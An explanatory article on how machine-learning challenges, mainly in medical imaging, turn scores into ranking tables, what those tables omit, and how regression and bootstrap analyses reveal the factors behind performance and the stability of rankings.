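# Ranking tables in machine-learning challenges: what they leave out and what analysing the factors behind performance would add

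## What is a machine-learning challenge, and how does its ranking come about?

In a machine-learning challenge, many teams build systems for the same task and the organisers score every system on the same test data. The teams do not get the correct answers for those data, and in many challenges they never see the data at all. The main result is usually a ranking table, which lists the entries from best to worst, with or without their scores. Challenges cover many kinds of problems, from predicting film ratings to forecasting financial markets. They have become the standard way of comparing methods in medical image analysis, where a typical problem is to find a tumour in a scan or trace the outline of an organ.

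One challenge often contains several tasks. *BIAS*, a guideline for reporting challenges (Maier-Hein, Martel and colleagues, 2019), gives the example of a challenge on CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) with one task to outline the liver and another to outline the kidney, each with its own ranking. *Why is the winner the best?* (Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues, 2023) calls each such task a competition and counts 80 competitions in the 35 challenges of two imaging conferences in 2021. A submission is one finished system that a team enters in a competition. A test case is the unit of data for which the system produces one result, typically one patient's scan.

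Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, found 249 biomedical imaging challenges between 2018 and 2023, which included 458 competitions. The median number of teams was 12, but the largest field had 3,308, and the median on Kaggle, a general competition platform, was 1,347. The median test set held 102 cases. Two thirds of the challenges took place at MICCAI, a yearly conference on medical image computing. The most common task was segmentation, which means marking which points of an image belong to an organ or a lesion. Outside medicine, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*, counted 367 contests in 2023 that had either a conference behind them or more than $1,000 in prizes. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, accepted 16 contests for the tenth edition of its competition track.

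### The case for hidden test data

Before challenges existed, a researcher with a new segmentation method would test it on private scans and report a score. Scores from different groups were hard to compare because the scans differed in quantity and difficulty, and each group established the correct answer in its own way. In 1986 Keith Price complained that computer vision had "a dearth of good evaluations and comparisons". Two decades later, van Ginneken, Heimann and Styner (2007) still found this complaint all too familiar in *3D Segmentation in the Clinic*.

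The usual remedy was for researchers to program the rival methods themselves and run everything on one data set. But *Why Challenges?* (van Ginneken, 2015) explains that many of these methods are complicated and best understood by the people who developed them. Someone else's version may contain mistakes or be badly tuned for the task. Researchers are also unlikely to spend weeks tuning a method that their own is supposed to beat. In a challenge, each team prepares its own system, so a rival's faulty or badly tuned version can't be the reason for a poor score.

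Organisers also withhold the answers because a team that has them can keep adjusting its system until the score rises, and the score then reflects the adjusting. In a 1997 comparison of methods for aligning brain images, Jay West, J. Michael Fitzpatrick and colleagues withheld the correct alignments until participants had sent in their results. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Is the winner really the best?*, consider that study the first known effort of its kind in biomedical imaging, though researchers in text retrieval had run systematic evaluations since the 1960s.

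Interest broadened with a MICCAI workshop in 2007, for which van Ginneken and colleagues set the tasks of outlining the liver and outlining the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Forty-four teams registered. The organisers worried that withholding the answers might not be enough, since a team with the test images on its own computers can adapt its system to them, even unintentionally. So they held back a second set of test images until the workshop began, and gave the teams three hours to return their results.

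Organisers now more often ask teams for the system itself, packaged with everything it needs to run, and test it on images that no team has seen. Until 2021, more than 70% of competitions each year asked teams for results. Reinke and colleagues report that in 2023, 75% asked for the algorithm or its code. *ISLES'24* (2024), which sets out the design of a challenge on predicting the damage after a stroke, describes a strict version in which the organisers run each algorithm only once on the secret data, so nobody can look at a bad result and correct it by hand.

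Individual researchers, institutes and scientific societies organise most of these events, usually on an outside platform, as 317 of the 367 contests counted by Ustyuzhanin and Carlens were. The organisers typically define the problem and supply the data, while the platform collects submissions, computes scores and updates the table. Grand Challenge, a platform for medical imaging, also runs the submitted algorithms on secret test data. For its 2026 conference, MICCAI registers the full design of every accepted challenge in a public archive, and organisers must justify any later change to the metric or ranking rule and get it approved.

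### From a submission to a score

The 2019 Kidney and Kidney Tumor Segmentation Challenge (KiTS19) is a good example because *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation* (Heller, Isensee and colleagues, 2019) documents nearly every step. The organisers collected CT scans of 300 patients who had had surgery for suspected kidney cancer. Students supervised by a clinician outlined the kidneys and tumours, and these outlines served as the reference, a stand-in for the correct answer. In March the organisers released 210 scans with outlines for training. On 15 July they released the other 90 without outlines, and teams had two weeks to submit their own.

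Each team could have only one entry in the final table. Otherwise a team could submit many variants and withdraw all but the luckiest, and its score would overstate how well the system works. Teams could ask at most twice for an approximate score on a random half of the test scans, mainly to check that their files were in order. Submissions came from 126 user accounts. Twenty of these belonged to teams that had already submitted, and six more did not properly describe their method, which left 100 submissions to rank.

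For every test scan, a submission consists of a label for each voxel, the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel: kidney, tumour or neither. A metric is a formula that turns the comparison between these labels and the reference into a number. KiTS19 used the Dice coefficient, as did 92% of the segmentation competitions up to 2016 that Maier-Hein and colleagues examined. If P is the set of voxels that the submission marks as tumour, and T the set that the reference marks as tumour, then

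$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap T|}{|P| + |T|}$$

where the vertical bars stand for the number of voxels in a set and P ∩ T is the part the two sets share. The value is 0 when they do not overlap at all and 1 when they are identical.

Suppose a tumour fills 1,000 voxels in the reference. A submission that marks 800 voxels, 720 of them correctly, gets a Dice coefficient of 2 × 720 / (800 + 1,000) = 0.80. Another marks 1,250 voxels, 900 of them correctly, and gets 2 × 900 / (1,250 + 1,000), which is also 0.80. The first missed 280 voxels of tumour and marked 80 voxels of healthy tissue, while the second missed only 100 but marked 350. A surgeon might care a good deal about that difference, but the Dice coefficient alone does not show it.

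The KiTS19 organisers averaged the Dice values for kidney and tumour on each scan, then averaged the results over all 90 scans. The winning submission, from Fabian Isensee and Klaus Maier-Hein of the German Cancer Research Center, scored 0.974 for kidney and 0.851 for tumour, which gave it a composite score of 0.912 and first place. When the organisers repeated the annotation process on 30 of the training scans, the two sets of outlines agreed with a Dice value of 0.983 for kidney and 0.923 for tumour. The winner's kidney score was close to this level of human consistency, but its tumour score was about 0.07 lower.

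On one of the 90 scans, the top five submissions and most of the other 95 missed the tumour almost completely. They mistook a cyst in the same kidney for the tumour. Such a failure lowers a submission's mean tumour Dice by about 0.01, and a reader could not detect it from the composite score.

Many organisers use more than one metric. The 2007 workshop used five, including the difference in volume and the largest distance between the two surfaces. Van Ginneken and colleagues converted each metric into points and averaged them. A perfect result earned 100 points and, for the liver, the result an independent human observer would achieve earned 75. That observer was a medical student who had never segmented a liver before. Organisers also need a rule for a system that returns nothing for a test case. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2019) note in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing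 and visualizing challenge results* that organisers typically assign an unfavourable value, such as a Dice of 0.

### From scores to ranks

Once every submission has a score on every test case, the organisers have to reduce those scores to one rank per submission. KiTS19 averaged each submission's scores and sorted the averages, a method Wiesenfarth and colleagues call aggregate-then-rank. The other common method, rank-then-aggregate, is to rank the submissions separately on each test case and then average each submission's ranks. The two methods can place the same two submissions in opposite orders.

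In a hypothetical challenge, three submissions receive Dice scores on five test cases. A scores 0.90 on four cases and fails on the fifth with 0.20. B scores 0.85 on the first four and 0.80 on the fifth. C scores 0.80 on the first four and 0.82 on the fifth.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice on each of cases 1 to 4 | 0.90 (rank 1) | 0.85 (rank 2) | 0.80 (rank 3) |
| Dice on case 5 | 0.20 (rank 3) | 0.80 (rank 2) | 0.82 (rank 1) |
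| Mean Dice | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.804 |
| Mean rank | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

With the same fifteen numbers, averaging first and then ranking gives the order B, C, A. Ranking each case first and then averaging the ranks gives A, B, C, which moves A from last place to first.

The rankings differ because of the fifth case, where A's score of 0.20 lowers its mean by 0.14. Ranking each case separately ignores the size of that failure. A would also have come third with 0.79, and one third place in five cases does little harm to its overall position. B wins by mean Dice without having the best score on any case. Whether A or B deserves to win depends on what the system is for. If missing a tumour in one patient out of five is intolerable, A should not be near the top. If a clinician will check every outline anyway, A saves the most correcting on most patients. The result of aggregate-then-rank also depends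 on how the scores are aggregated. Using the median instead of the mean gives A 0.90, B 0.85 and C 0.80, which puts A first again.

Both orders are in use. Among competitions up to 2016 that ranked on a single metric, Maier-Hein and colleagues found that 70% aggregated before ranking and 1% ranked before aggregating. Several recent segmentation challenges do the latter. *BraTS-PEDs* (2024), on brain tumours in children, ranked each submission on every combination of 24 patients, three tumour regions and two metrics, then averaged the 144 ranks to get the final order. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) averaged six ranks per case in the same way, so that the winner would be consistent across heart structures and metrics. *The MICCAI Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) Challenge 2024* (2025) notes that this method also keeps any single case from dominating the result,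 which is why A's failure counted for so little.

Organisers also need a rule for ties. If three submissions share second place on a case, the FeTS organisers give each the average of ranks 2, 3 and 4, which is 3. All three would get rank 2 under the convention that Wiesenfarth and colleagues describe.

The finished table can look like the one in *Automated segmentation of pediatric neuroblastoma on multi-modal MRI* (2025), which reports on a challenge on a childhood cancer. It lists each team's median Dice, two further metrics, a rank for each metric and a final rank. The runner-up was third on Dice and second on the other two metrics. The winner's median Dice was 0.82, with individual cases ranging from 0.00 to 0.93. Many tables don't give such a range, but even this one doesn't show which tumours scored 0.00 or what they had in common. The order may also be less stable than it looks, because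 changing a few test cases can change real rankings.

### Relating performance to recorded factors

An analysis of factors uses the same scores to examine what is associated with high or low performance. A factor is any recorded property that may affect performance. Some factors describe the test case, such as the size of the tumour or the thickness of the slices in the scan. Others describe the submission, such as whether its builders first trained it on other data sets (pre-training) or whether it combines the outputs of several models (ensembling). Factors can also describe the team, for example its experience or the hours it spent studying failures. This method is different from factor analysis in psychometrics, which infers a few unobserved traits, such as verbal ability, from the correlations between many test scores. Here the factors are already recorded, and the aim is to find out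 how performance changes with each.

The basic tool is regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes, on average, when one factor changes and the other factors in the model stay the same. For each of the 90 test scans in KiTS19, Heller and colleagues averaged the tumour Dice of all the submissions. They then used regression to relate this average to the tumour's size and subtype, whether there was more than one tumour, the slice thickness and the length of the scan. Tumour size had a coefficient of 0.043 per centimetre, so the model predicts an average Dice about 0.086 higher for a tumour two centimetres larger if the other factors are the same. This linear approximation cannot hold for all tumour sizes, because Dice cannot exceed 1.

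Each coefficient came with a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large in the data if the factor really had none. For tumour size it was about 5 in 100 billion, so chance is not a serious explanation. For slice thickness it was 0.61, so data like these would be quite ordinary if slice thickness made no difference. Slice thickness may still have an effect that is too small for 90 scans to reveal.

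A confidence interval is often more informative, because it gives a range of plausible values for the quantity. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In *TriALS*, a challenge on liver lesions, Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists outline the same lesions on 16 scans. The mean Dice between the two was 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.540 to 0.934. The winning submission scored 0.791 on scans from the same Egyptian hospital, which the organisers call consistent with human-level performance. That score does fall within the interval, but the interval is so wide that 0.60 would too, and the organisers advise treating the interval as a rough reference range.

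Heller and colleagues averaged over submissions, which kept the arithmetic simple but made it impossible to explain why one submission did better than another. The alternative is to keep all 9,000 tumour scores, one for each of 100 submissions on each of 90 scans. An ordinary regression would wrongly treat these scores as independent. A scan with a misleading cyst lowers nearly a hundred scores at once, and a weak submission lowers ninety. Ignoring this dependence usually makes p-values much too small.

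A mixed model is a regression that allows for such groups. The factors of interest, such as tumour size or pre-training, are fixed effects, and the model estimates a value for each. The groups are random effects, which means that each scan and each submission may shift all of its own scores up or down, and the model estimates how widely these shifts vary. Eisenmann and colleagues applied a mixed model to questionnaires from teams in many challenges, with the teams' reported strategies as fixed effects and the challenge as the random effect. Grouping by challenge makes sense because coming first among six teams is easier than coming first among a hundred. Their outcomes were yes or no, whereas Heller and colleagues used a Dice score. They fitted one model for whether a team won and another for whether it finished in the top 30%.

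## What do challenge reports publish, and what do they leave out?

Published challenge reports have seldom included a regression. Wiesenfarth and colleagues examined 83 biomedical imaging challenges with results published in journals. For 27% of them, the paper gave only final ranks or aggregated scores. Another 39% included boxplots, which show the median of each submission's scores and how widely they vary from case to case. None used a more advanced plot. In the study's preprint, they add that none of the 83 showed the uncertainty of its results in a figure.

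The 83 challenges come from a catalogue of 150 held between 2004 and 2016, which Maier-Hein and colleagues compiled for their 2018 study of rankings. The journal version, *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, describes how two observers independently recorded the details of each challenge and a third helped settle disagreements. The catalogue is careful but old. The 83 may also make the field's reporting look more complete than it was, since the 67 challenges without journal results probably published less.

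Boxplots improve on a list of ranks, but they don't show which scores from different submissions belong to the same test case. In KiTS19, nearly every submission missed the same tumour. A boxplot would show this as one low point per submission, without indicating that the points all belong to one patient. Roß, Bruno and colleagues (2021) complain in *How can we learn (more) from challenges?* that most reports neglect the question of which images make algorithms fail.

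A list of ranks without scores leaves out even more. Wiesenfarth and colleagues simulated two challenges with five algorithms each and identical ranking tables. In one, the algorithms' scores fell into separate ranges, so the first-ranked algorithm beat the second on every case. In the other, all the scores came from the same distribution, so the order was due to chance.

### What the BIAS guideline asks for

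The BIAS guideline grew out of the same catalogue. A group of 49 scientists listed 53 details that a reader needs to interpret a challenge, and Maier-Hein and colleagues report that the median paper covered 62% of them. Papers often did not explain how the organisers had turned scores into ranks, whether teams could add their own training data, or who had drawn the reference outlines. In the earlier example with submissions A, B and C, a reader who did not know how scores were turned into ranks could not know why A came first or last.

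The guideline has two parts: a checklist for the finished report, with 42 main items, and a form on which organisers describe the design before the challenge takes place. These are the items that matter most here:

| Subject | Item in the report checklist | Item in the design form | What organisers should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 30 | 27 | How scores become ranks, what happens to missing results, and why they chose this method |
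| Statistics | 31 | 28 | The statistical methods, including any check on how much the ranking varies, and the reasons for them |
| Team methods | 33b | none | A description of each method with its settings, or a link to one |
| Scores | 34 | none | Raw or aggregated scores, with a measure of variability |
| Further analyses | 36 | 29 | For example, combinations of several submissions, or problems they have in common |
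| Individual cases | 39b | none | A detailed analysis of cases on which most algorithms performed poorly |

A report that followed all of this would be far better than a list of ranks, but it could still leave out a good deal. Under item 34, organisers can give aggregated scores instead of raw ones, and item 36 applies only if they have done further analyses. Item 39b covers cases on which most submissions failed, but not those on which half succeeded and half failed, which are more useful for finding out which designs work. No item calls for organisers to estimate how performance changes with a property of the image or the system.

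Maier-Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it typically remains unknown which feature of an algorithm makes it better than its competitors. Many researchers believe, for example, that data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) often matters much more than the network's architecture. Checking this across challenges would require descriptions of the submissions in a common format. The guideline recommends such a format only as a future possibility, because the field lacks a shared terminology for describing submissions.

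*Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (2020) is an early report that includes roughly the analysis requested in item 39b. The organisers took the 100 test cases with the worst performance and examined which image artefacts had caused the main failures. This is a sensible first step, but the worst cases need a comparison group. If 60 of the worst 100 images contained smoke, that would suggest smoke was a cause only if fewer than 60% of the remaining images contained it.

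Method descriptions have the same problem. The guideline lets organisers restrict a paper to selected teams, such as the best ten. A reader may then learn that all ten used ensembling, but not whether the bottom ten did too.

### A template for the paper after the challenge

Marot, Rousseau and Xu (2023), in *Towards impactful challenges*, go further towards explaining results. They recommend that organisers send every team a questionnaire, called the fact sheet, to gather material for a post-challenge paper. It covers the techniques and computing resources the team used, the hours it spent and what it already knew about the problem. They advise organisers to announce the fact sheet in the last days of the contest, before people move on to other things, and to stress that answers from low-ranked teams are useful.

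Marot and colleagues provide a template for the paper itself, which covers how the scores developed during the contest, whether the ranking is stable, and a deeper analysis of the submissions. For the deeper analysis, organisers first try to reproduce the winning methods and score them on additional metrics. They then run an ablation study, in which they divide each system into steps, such as preparing the data or training the model, and swap the options at each step to measure what each contributes. Marot and colleagues warn that the ablation study takes a lot of work, because the steps don't always separate cleanly and organisers have to modify many systems.

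Some of the recommended analyses take much less work. Organisers of a challenge with several data sets can compute two kinds of difficulty for each one from scores they already have. Intrinsic difficulty is the maximum possible score minus the best participant's score, and modelling difficulty is the best participant's score minus that of a simple baseline. If the maximum is 1, the best participant scores 0.9 and the baseline scores 0.6, the intrinsic difficulty is 0.1 and the modelling difficulty is 0.3. Organisers should look for data sets like this, where good methods score much higher than the baseline and come close to the maximum.

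TrackML, a challenge in particle physics, shows what a ranking can conceal. After the contest, the organisers plotted how often the leading submissions, and a few lower-ranked ones, found the correct clusters of data points against six properties of the clusters' shape and size. For one property, the submission in 100th place improved over a range where none of the others did. Its builder had accidentally tuned it to abnormal clusters, which gave it a poor overall score but interested the physicists. They would never have noticed this in a table sorted by rank.

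### Signs of change in recent reports

Two recent reports suggest that organisers now document the ranking method more carefully, while information about the submissions remains hard to get. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, published in 2025, describes a challenge that tested brain tumour segmentation at many institutions. The organisers ranked the submissions separately at each institution and averaged those ranks. They justified this, as item 30 requires, by explaining that each institution's data have their own characteristics and that averaging over all cases at once would have let the sites with the most cases dominate.

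The 2026 report on *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* is just as explicit about its ranking. The organisers used three metrics, counting the Dice coefficient twice, and kept them from the previous edition so that readers could compare the two. They also reviewed the design of the submitted algorithms, which comes closer to an analysis of the factors behind performance. But they had to take most details from the teams' preprints and, where these were ambiguous, infer them from program logs and published code.

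The shift towards submitting algorithms has made this kind of reconstruction possible, because organisers who receive only finished outlines have no program logs to consult. But it is a slow way to learn what a team could have stated on a form. Two reports are also too few to show much about the field as a whole, and assessing it would take a new count like the one Wiesenfarth and colleagues made.

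### What a rank can't tell the reader

The argument against publishing little more than ranks is that most readers need to know what to build next, or where an existing system will fail. Marot and colleagues list a wide range of readers, including researchers who want to use a method on their own problem and investors looking for a promising approach.

A rank combines many causes in a single number. Suppose the winner of a challenge scores 0.03 higher than the runner-up. The winner pre-trained its network on other scans, combined five models and spent 400 hours on the task. The runner-up did neither of the first two and spent 100 hours. Any of these differences could account for the whole 0.03, or one of them could have lowered the winner's score by 0.02 while the others more than made up for it. The table would look the same either way, so the next team can't tell from it which of the three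 to copy.

A submission's mean score also depends on the mix of test cases. For example, submission X might have a mean Dice of 0.90 on large tumours and 0.50 on small ones, while Y has 0.80 and 0.70. If 80% of the test cases have large tumours, X wins with 0.82 against 0.78. If only half do, Y wins with 0.75 against 0.70. The order changes when the share of large tumours drops below two thirds. A hospital that mostly sees small tumours should choose Y, but it can only know this if the organisers publish the scores by tumour size.

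If both premises hold, a rank alone can't tell readers why a system won. But someone who only wants a working system could use the winner without knowing why it won. *A Framework for Challenge Design* (2019) distinguishes insight challenges, which explore a problem, from deployment challenges, which test whether an algorithm solves it. An insight challenge's table is a rough estimate that needs further analysis, while a deployment challenge's table should be precise enough to show whether the problem is solved. A buyer whose patients resemble those in a well-designed deployment challenge may need little more than the table with its scores.

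Even this buyer needs access to the winning tool. *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons*, a 2023 paper about a public collection of cancer images, points out that most challenges do not require teams to share their tools publicly, and concludes that the table may be of limited value to prospective users. This argument applies fully to the 27% of reports that published only ranks or aggregates, but is weaker for reports that describe every method and publish every score, since their readers have much more than a rank to go on.

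### The scores in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The clearest worked example, the AI Cyber Challenge, comes from outside medicine. It was run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and teams built systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Seven finalists competed for about 143 hours in August 2025. They were scored on 48 projects based on real open-source programs, with 63 known flaws, most of them planted by the organisers. A system earned up to 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw, up to 6 for a patch that repaired it, and up to 7 more for correctly linking its findings about the same flaw.

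Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, Trail of Bits, with 219.4. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the code of all seven systems, the competition database and the teams' own accounts. They attribute most of the gap to stability, meaning whether a system kept running, rather than to better methods for finding and repairing flaws.

| Team | Final score | Points for triggering flaws | Points for patches | What the review found |
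|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | Active in all seven phases, but failed on every task from one Java project |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | Stopped gaining ground after phase 3 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | Stopped gaining ground after phase 4; lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | Lost 13.5 points for inaccurate submissions |
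| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | Several system faults, including a wrongly set budget for language models |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | A software bug cost it most of its patch points |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | The central scheduler ran out of memory and the system stopped working |

The team in sixth place had the second-highest score for triggering flaws, but a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches kept it near the bottom. Strategy decided second place. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits 220, but Theori had submitted so many wrong answers that it dropped to third. The two teams' progress probably stalled because of a single project, the network analysis program Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

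To measure what the final scores could not show, Zhang and colleagues then ran a few standard techniques on each of the 63 flaws under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program varied inputs until it crashes, triggered 34 of them. Two general-purpose repair agents, which received the triggering inputs in advance, correctly patched 31 and 33. They conclude that a system that had applied these techniques reliably throughout the contest would have finished in the top three, a finding more useful than the ranking to anyone planning a system for a similar contest.

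The evidence that stability mattered is good but indirect. It comes from scores over time, the teams' accounts and incomplete logs, and Zhang and colleagues present their explanations of specific breakdowns as the most likely hypotheses. They did not rerun the runner-up's system with more disk space, so nobody knows how many points it lost to its breakdown. They also did no ablation, which would have required moving seven large and very different systems onto one platform. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, which also supported the work with a gift. But they list Team Atlanta's failures too, and explaining the results by its rivals' breakdowns hardly exaggerates how good its methods were.

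Some uncertainty remains partly because the organisers had designed their logging for live monitoring and scoring. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether a low score came from weak methods, a system crash or a failed strategy. High scores are better evidence about a team's methods, because a system can't collect points for patches without being able to write them.

### In defence of the ranking table

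Ranking tables have survived for good reasons. They settle who gets the prize, and they motivate people. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2018) urges researchers to look past rankings but grants that they can boost competition and give a quick overview. Van Ginneken recalls that the 2007 liver workshop, with its live contest and prizes, filled the room, and that the challenge was still receiving submissions thirteen years later. Marot and colleagues describe ranking everyone in a single order as a deliberate choice that suits a competition. Rankings are also hard to spin, because a rule fixed in advance produces one order whatever the organisers prefer. They also take almost no work to produce once the scores exist.

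Publishing a fuller report need not interfere with choosing a winner, since the organisers can apply the announced rule, award the prize and publish their analysis later. They can also reward more than one achievement, as AutoPET did with separate awards for overall performance, robustness across different data sources and an outstanding scientific or engineering contribution.

Extra reporting is also fairly unlikely to discourage teams if it doesn't give them too much work, though a long compulsory questionnaire might put some off. Marot and colleagues note that, unless the platform already requires teams to share their code, organisers can compel only prizewinners to do so, and that the others often don't bother. Teams that intend to sell their system may also have commercial reasons to keep its details private.

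Spin is a more serious worry, because an organiser who runs twenty analyses can put the most flattering one in the abstract, and a team in eighth place can announce that it came first on small tumours. A ranking rule leaves much less room for this, at least once the challenge has begun. Organisers can guard against spin by setting out their statistical methods and further analyses beforehand, in items 28 and 29 of the BIAS guideline's design form. MICCAI began publishing these designs in 2020. By June of that year, 8 of its 28 challenges had made changes, mostly to their schedules because of the pandemic, and anyone could see the changes. Organisers can still explore the data afterwards, provided they label the results as exploratory.

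Defenders of rankings are right that analysing the factors behind performance takes a lot of time and money. Marot and colleagues recommend that organisers applying for funding plan at least a year for the work after a challenge. The laboratory tests of the two repair agents in the cyber challenge cost only about $340 in language-model fees, but experts also spent two person-weeks checking the patches by hand, and fuzzing took 8,906 hours of processor time. A full ablation would have taken far more time and money.

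Some additions take little work. Organisers of a segmentation challenge already have the scores for each test case. They can publish these with the table by adding one file, and other researchers can then do much of the analysis themselves.

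## How far can the order in a ranking table be trusted?

The winner of a challenge can change when the organisers switch to a similar metric, average the scores differently, ask another expert to draw the reference outlines or leave out a few test cases. Maier-Hein and colleagues showed this in the 2018 study for which they catalogued 150 challenges comprising 549 competitions. They recalculated the rankings of 56 segmentation competitions from 2015 under different conditions.

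Some of the largest changes in ranking came from changing the metric. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between a submitted outline and the reference, so a single stray voxel can greatly increase it. A common variant ignores the most extreme 5% of distances. In one competition, switching to this variant moved the submission in tenth and last place to first.

The order also depended on how scores were combined. In some competitions, nearly every team changed places when the median replaced the mean, or when teams were ranked on each test case and those ranks were then averaged. Rankings varied less with the choice of test cases when organisers used the mean and averaged scores before ranking. But a more stable method isn't necessarily better, since ranking teams alphabetically would be perfectly stable without measuring performance.

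Four competitions had reference outlines from more than one annotator, giving 13 pairs of annotators to compare. Switching from one annotator's outlines to the other's changed the ranking for 15% of these pairs with the Dice coefficient, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with its variant. This evidence is weak because ten of the 13 pairs came from a single competition with five annotators.

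The most quoted results concern the choice of test cases. When Maier-Hein and colleagues redrew the cases at random, the same team stayed first in only 21% of competitions ranked by the Dice coefficient, 11% ranked by the Hausdorff distance and 9% ranked by the variant. In one competition, leaving out a single case could change the winner, and two thirds of the losing teams could have won this way. The median test set across the whole catalogue had only 20 cases. Reinke and colleagues later found a median of 102, so the 2018 percentages are a poor guide to a typical challenge today.

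Teams could also have exploited gaps in the rules. For 82% of the competitions in the catalogue, the organisers did not explain how they treated missing results. If they averaged only the results a team submitted, the team could raise its mean by omitting the scans it found hardest.

### How the bootstrap measures uncertainty in a ranking

The ideal way to find out how much a ranking depends on its test cases would be to collect many new test sets and rank the submissions on each. This is far too expensive, so statisticians imitate it with the cases they already have. The method is called the bootstrap, and for a test set of n cases it works like this:

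1. Draw n cases at random, with replacement. Some cases turn up several times and others not at all. On average about 63% of the cases appear at least once.
2. Look up every submission's existing scores on the drawn cases and apply the official ranking rule to them. Nobody has to run any system again.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 1,000, and count how often each submission takes each rank.

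Each draw selects a case for all submissions at once, so a scan that was hard for everyone stays hard for everyone.

In the earlier example, submission B won on mean Dice because A had failed badly on one of the five cases. That case is absent from about 33% of redraws, and A wins all of them. B wins about 67% of redraws, and C wins fewer than 1%. B's first place in the table therefore depends on whether one difficult patient is in the test set.

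Kendall's tau condenses the comparison of two rankings into one number. It looks at every pair of submissions and checks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The original ranking in the example is B, C, A. When a redraw leaves out A's bad case, the ranking becomes A, B, C. Of the three pairs, only B and C keep their order, so tau is (1 − 2) / 3, or about −0.33. In most other redraws the ranking stays the same and tau is 1. The median tau over all redraws is therefore 1, the best possible value, although the winner loses first place in a third of them. A reader who sees a high median tau should also check how often the winner came first.

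Tau can also compare the rankings produced by different annotators' outlines. In the 2018 study, it never fell below 0.78 when algorithms were ranked by the Dice coefficient, but it fell as low as −0.02 when they were ranked by the Hausdorff distance, so two annotators' outlines produced practically unrelated rankings.

Wiesenfarth and colleagues built these methods into a free software package, challengeR, which organisers can run on their table of scores. It draws several kinds of plot:

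| Plot | What it shows | What a dependable ranking looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Blob plot | How often each submission took each rank across the redraws, as blobs of different sizes | One large blob per submission |
| Violin plot | The spread of Kendall's tau across the redraws | Nearly all values close to 1 |
| Line plot | Each submission's rank under several ranking rules | Lines that don't cross |
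| Podium plot | Scores grouped by the rank they earned on each case, with lines joining the scores for the same case | Each rank belongs mostly to one submission |
| Ranking heatmap | The number of test cases on which each submission took each rank | Dark cells along the diagonal |
| Significance map | Which submissions score significantly higher than which others | Significant differences between most pairs |

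The podium plot becomes unreadable with many submissions, and the heatmap is easier to read when there are many cases.

For the significance map, challengeR compares each pair of submissions case by case with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on how often and by how much one outscores the other. Eleven submissions form 55 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold two or three pairs would look different by chance even if all the submissions were equally good. challengeR therefore applies Holm's correction, which makes the threshold stricter. Wiesenfarth and colleagues warn that a non-significant result may only mean that the test set was too small to reveal a difference.

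In two simulated challenges with identical ranking tables, bootstrapping easily distinguished the real order from the random one. Tau was 1 in every bootstrap sample when the algorithms' scores fell into separate ranges, but varied widely when the order was due to chance.

The bootstrap redraws only from the existing cases, so if all the scans come from one hospital, no redraw will contain a scan from another. It also keeps the reference outlines and the metric fixed, so a ranking can stay the same in every redraw and still change if a new annotator makes the outlines.

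### Stable and unstable rankings in recent challenges

More organisers now publish such an analysis, and the results vary widely. RARE25 is one of the less certain cases. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes how 11 teams in the challenge tried to find early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a gullet condition that occasionally leads to cancer. The organisers set each system to catch 90% of the abnormal images and ranked it by the share of its alarms that were correct. The winner, a team from the German Cancer Research Center, came first in 60.0% of 1,000 redraws. The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, came first in 30.0%, and a third team in 6.9%.

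The test set had more than 26,000 images, but each redraw used all 23,176 normal images and only about 232 of the 3,232 abnormal ones. The organisers wanted one abnormal image per hundred normal ones, as in routine check-ups. The 60.0% therefore describes a test with that few abnormal images, and the ranking might look steadier if each redraw used as many as the organisers had collected. On the other hand, keeping every normal image left out one source of uncertainty, since false alarms come from normal images.

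The choice of metric had an even greater effect on which system came first. The organisers also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a system separates abnormal from normal images across all alarm settings. By this metric, the Tokyo team came first in 58.0% of redraws and two other teams in 40.2% and 1.4%, which leaves at most 0.4% for the official winner. The organisers had good reason to prefer their main metric, because a clinic has to choose one alarm setting and accept the false alarms that come with it.

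The ranking in LNQ 2023 was much more stable. *LNQ 2023 challenge* (Dorent, Khajavi and colleagues, 2024) reports on six teams that outlined enlarged lymph nodes on 100 chest CT scans. The winner came first in all 1,000 redraws and under every ranking rule the organisers tried. The median tau was 1, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.87 to 1. Six teams form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.87 means that only one pair of neighbouring teams had swapped places. The fourth and fifth teams had the same average rank to one decimal place, so many of the swaps were probably between them.

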